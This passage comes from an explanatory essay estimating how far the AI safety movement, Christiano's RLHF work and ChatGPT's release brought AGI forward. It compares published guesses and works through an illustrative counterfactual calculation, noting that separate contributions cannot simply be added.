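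The two sides end up closer than they began. The critic puts total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. The other side estimates that AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimates 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that money aimed directly at AGI speeds it up several times more than money for ordinary applications does.

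Another commenter objects to the claim that somebody would soon have done the work anyway. If RLHF was coming regardless, the commenter argues, then Christiano's early work achieved nothing for safety either. The reply is that doing something sooner matters, and that this is the main effect anyone has in science. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts that timing matters but uses it to argue against Christiano. It says that pushing AI forward does much more harm than it may appear to, and that merely plausible arguments are not a good enough reason to do it.

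### Estimates for the whole movement

People who count more of the AI safety movement's influence estimate a larger speedup. In 2023 the organization that runs the forum LessWrong closed an office it had provided for AI safety researchers, partly because its leaders feared that their movement was doing harm. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) guessed that RLHF research had caused a huge rise in AI investment. They worried more broadly that people concerned about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

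In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one person estimates that the warnings brought AGI around five years closer. Another gives only a 3 percent chance that they brought it more than a decade closer, because computing would have become cheap enough within ten years for somebody to try the same things. A third argues that even starting serious work ten years earlier would bring AGI less than four years closer. Video games would have kept graphics chips improving, so a world that started later would have had much better chips and caught up quickly.

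*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. People there discover language models in a "productivity spring" of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT came out in our world, and use them in offices without discussing catastrophe. The essay warns against drawing strong conclusions from fiction, but fairly points out that the same people who sped up AI also made its companies talk about safety.

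These estimates run from days to years, and most of the spread comes from what each one removes.

| What the estimate removes | What comes later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI | Powerful AI | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks, or 8 to 16 |
| Yudkowsky's influence on Bostrom, Hassabis and Altman | Wide use of language models | About 2.5 years |
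| The movement around AI safety | AGI | About 5 years |

Most people who made these guesses belong to the movement whose influence they were estimating. They know it well, but they may overrate its importance out of pride or guilt.

### An illustrative estimate

The following illustrative calculation estimates how much longer it would have taken to develop models as capable as those of late 2026 if nobody had warned about AI. Its inputs are judgments, and a reader who disagrees can replace them.

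For each pathway, let $c$ be the chance that some step in building AI depended on the warnings, and $h$ the number of months by which they would then have hurried it. Let $f$ be the fraction of the head start that remains at the end, after everyone else has had time to catch up. The acceleration in months is roughly

$$A = f \times (c_1h_1 + c_2h_2 + c_3h_3 + c_4h_4).$$

The table gives a range for each input, with a middle value in brackets.

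| Pathway | Step that came sooner | Chance $c$ | Months $h$ | Middle result $c \times h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility signal | Founders and investors take AGI seriously | 10–50% (30%) | 6–24 (12) | 3.6 |
| Better-us-than-them | OpenAI and Anthropic exist and enlarge language models | 30–80% (50%) | 12–36 (24) | 12.0 |
| Rival fear | Companies hurry because they fear another's AI | 10–40% (20%) | 3–12 (6) | 1.2 |
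| State patronage | Governments help to build AI | 5–20% (10%) | 0–6 (3) | 0.3 |

The second row is the largest because Altman's 2015 email is the closest thing to conclusive evidence in the AI case, and because other companies had declined to build anything like GPT-3. The figure for state patronage is small because governments mostly had other reasons to support AI. The middle results add up to 17.1 months. If $f$ is 0.4, the highest value consistent with the argument about cheaper chips, the acceleration is about 7 months.

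### Why the months do not simply add up

Adding the four rows can overstate or understate their combined effect. Suppose a breakthrough needs both company A and company B, and would otherwise come 12 months later. Removing either company delays it by 12 months, but removing both also delays it by 12 months, not the 24 you get by adding. If either company would have been enough, removing just one causes no delay, so the sum is zero, even though removing both delays the breakthrough by 12 months.

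The AI companies show both patterns. OpenAI was founded partly in response to DeepMind, so the table counts some months twice, in the first row and again in the second. Google's hurry after ChatGPT likewise depended on both OpenAI and Google's own fear. But after 2021, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have partly replaced the other, so removing them one at a time understates their joint effect.

Commenters on Christiano's post ran into the same difficulty. One complained that if ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion of investment, then OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the transformer and a dozen other causes deserved as much, and the total would far exceed the variation in investment to be explained. Another pointed out that if a company needed both its founders, each is responsible for the whole company, so their separate effects add up to twice the total effect. Large individual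 estimates can therefore all be correct, but they can't be added together to get the total effect.

The result depends most on $f$, because $f$ multiplies every row. With everything else at its middle value, changing $f$ from 0.1 to 1 moves the result from less than 2 months to 17. Changing the chance in the second row from 30 to 80 percent moves it from about 5 months to about 10, and changing the head start in that row from 12 months to 36 moves it from about 4 months to about 9.

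People disagree about $f$ more than about any of the history. Christiano's argument that delays undo themselves implies that $f$ is low. Others think that early products attract money, talent and chip factories, which bring still more progress, so $f$ could even be above 1. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, which seems to favor a low value. But the Chinese companies had American models to learn from and knew that the approach worked, which nobody would have shown them in a world without OpenAI.
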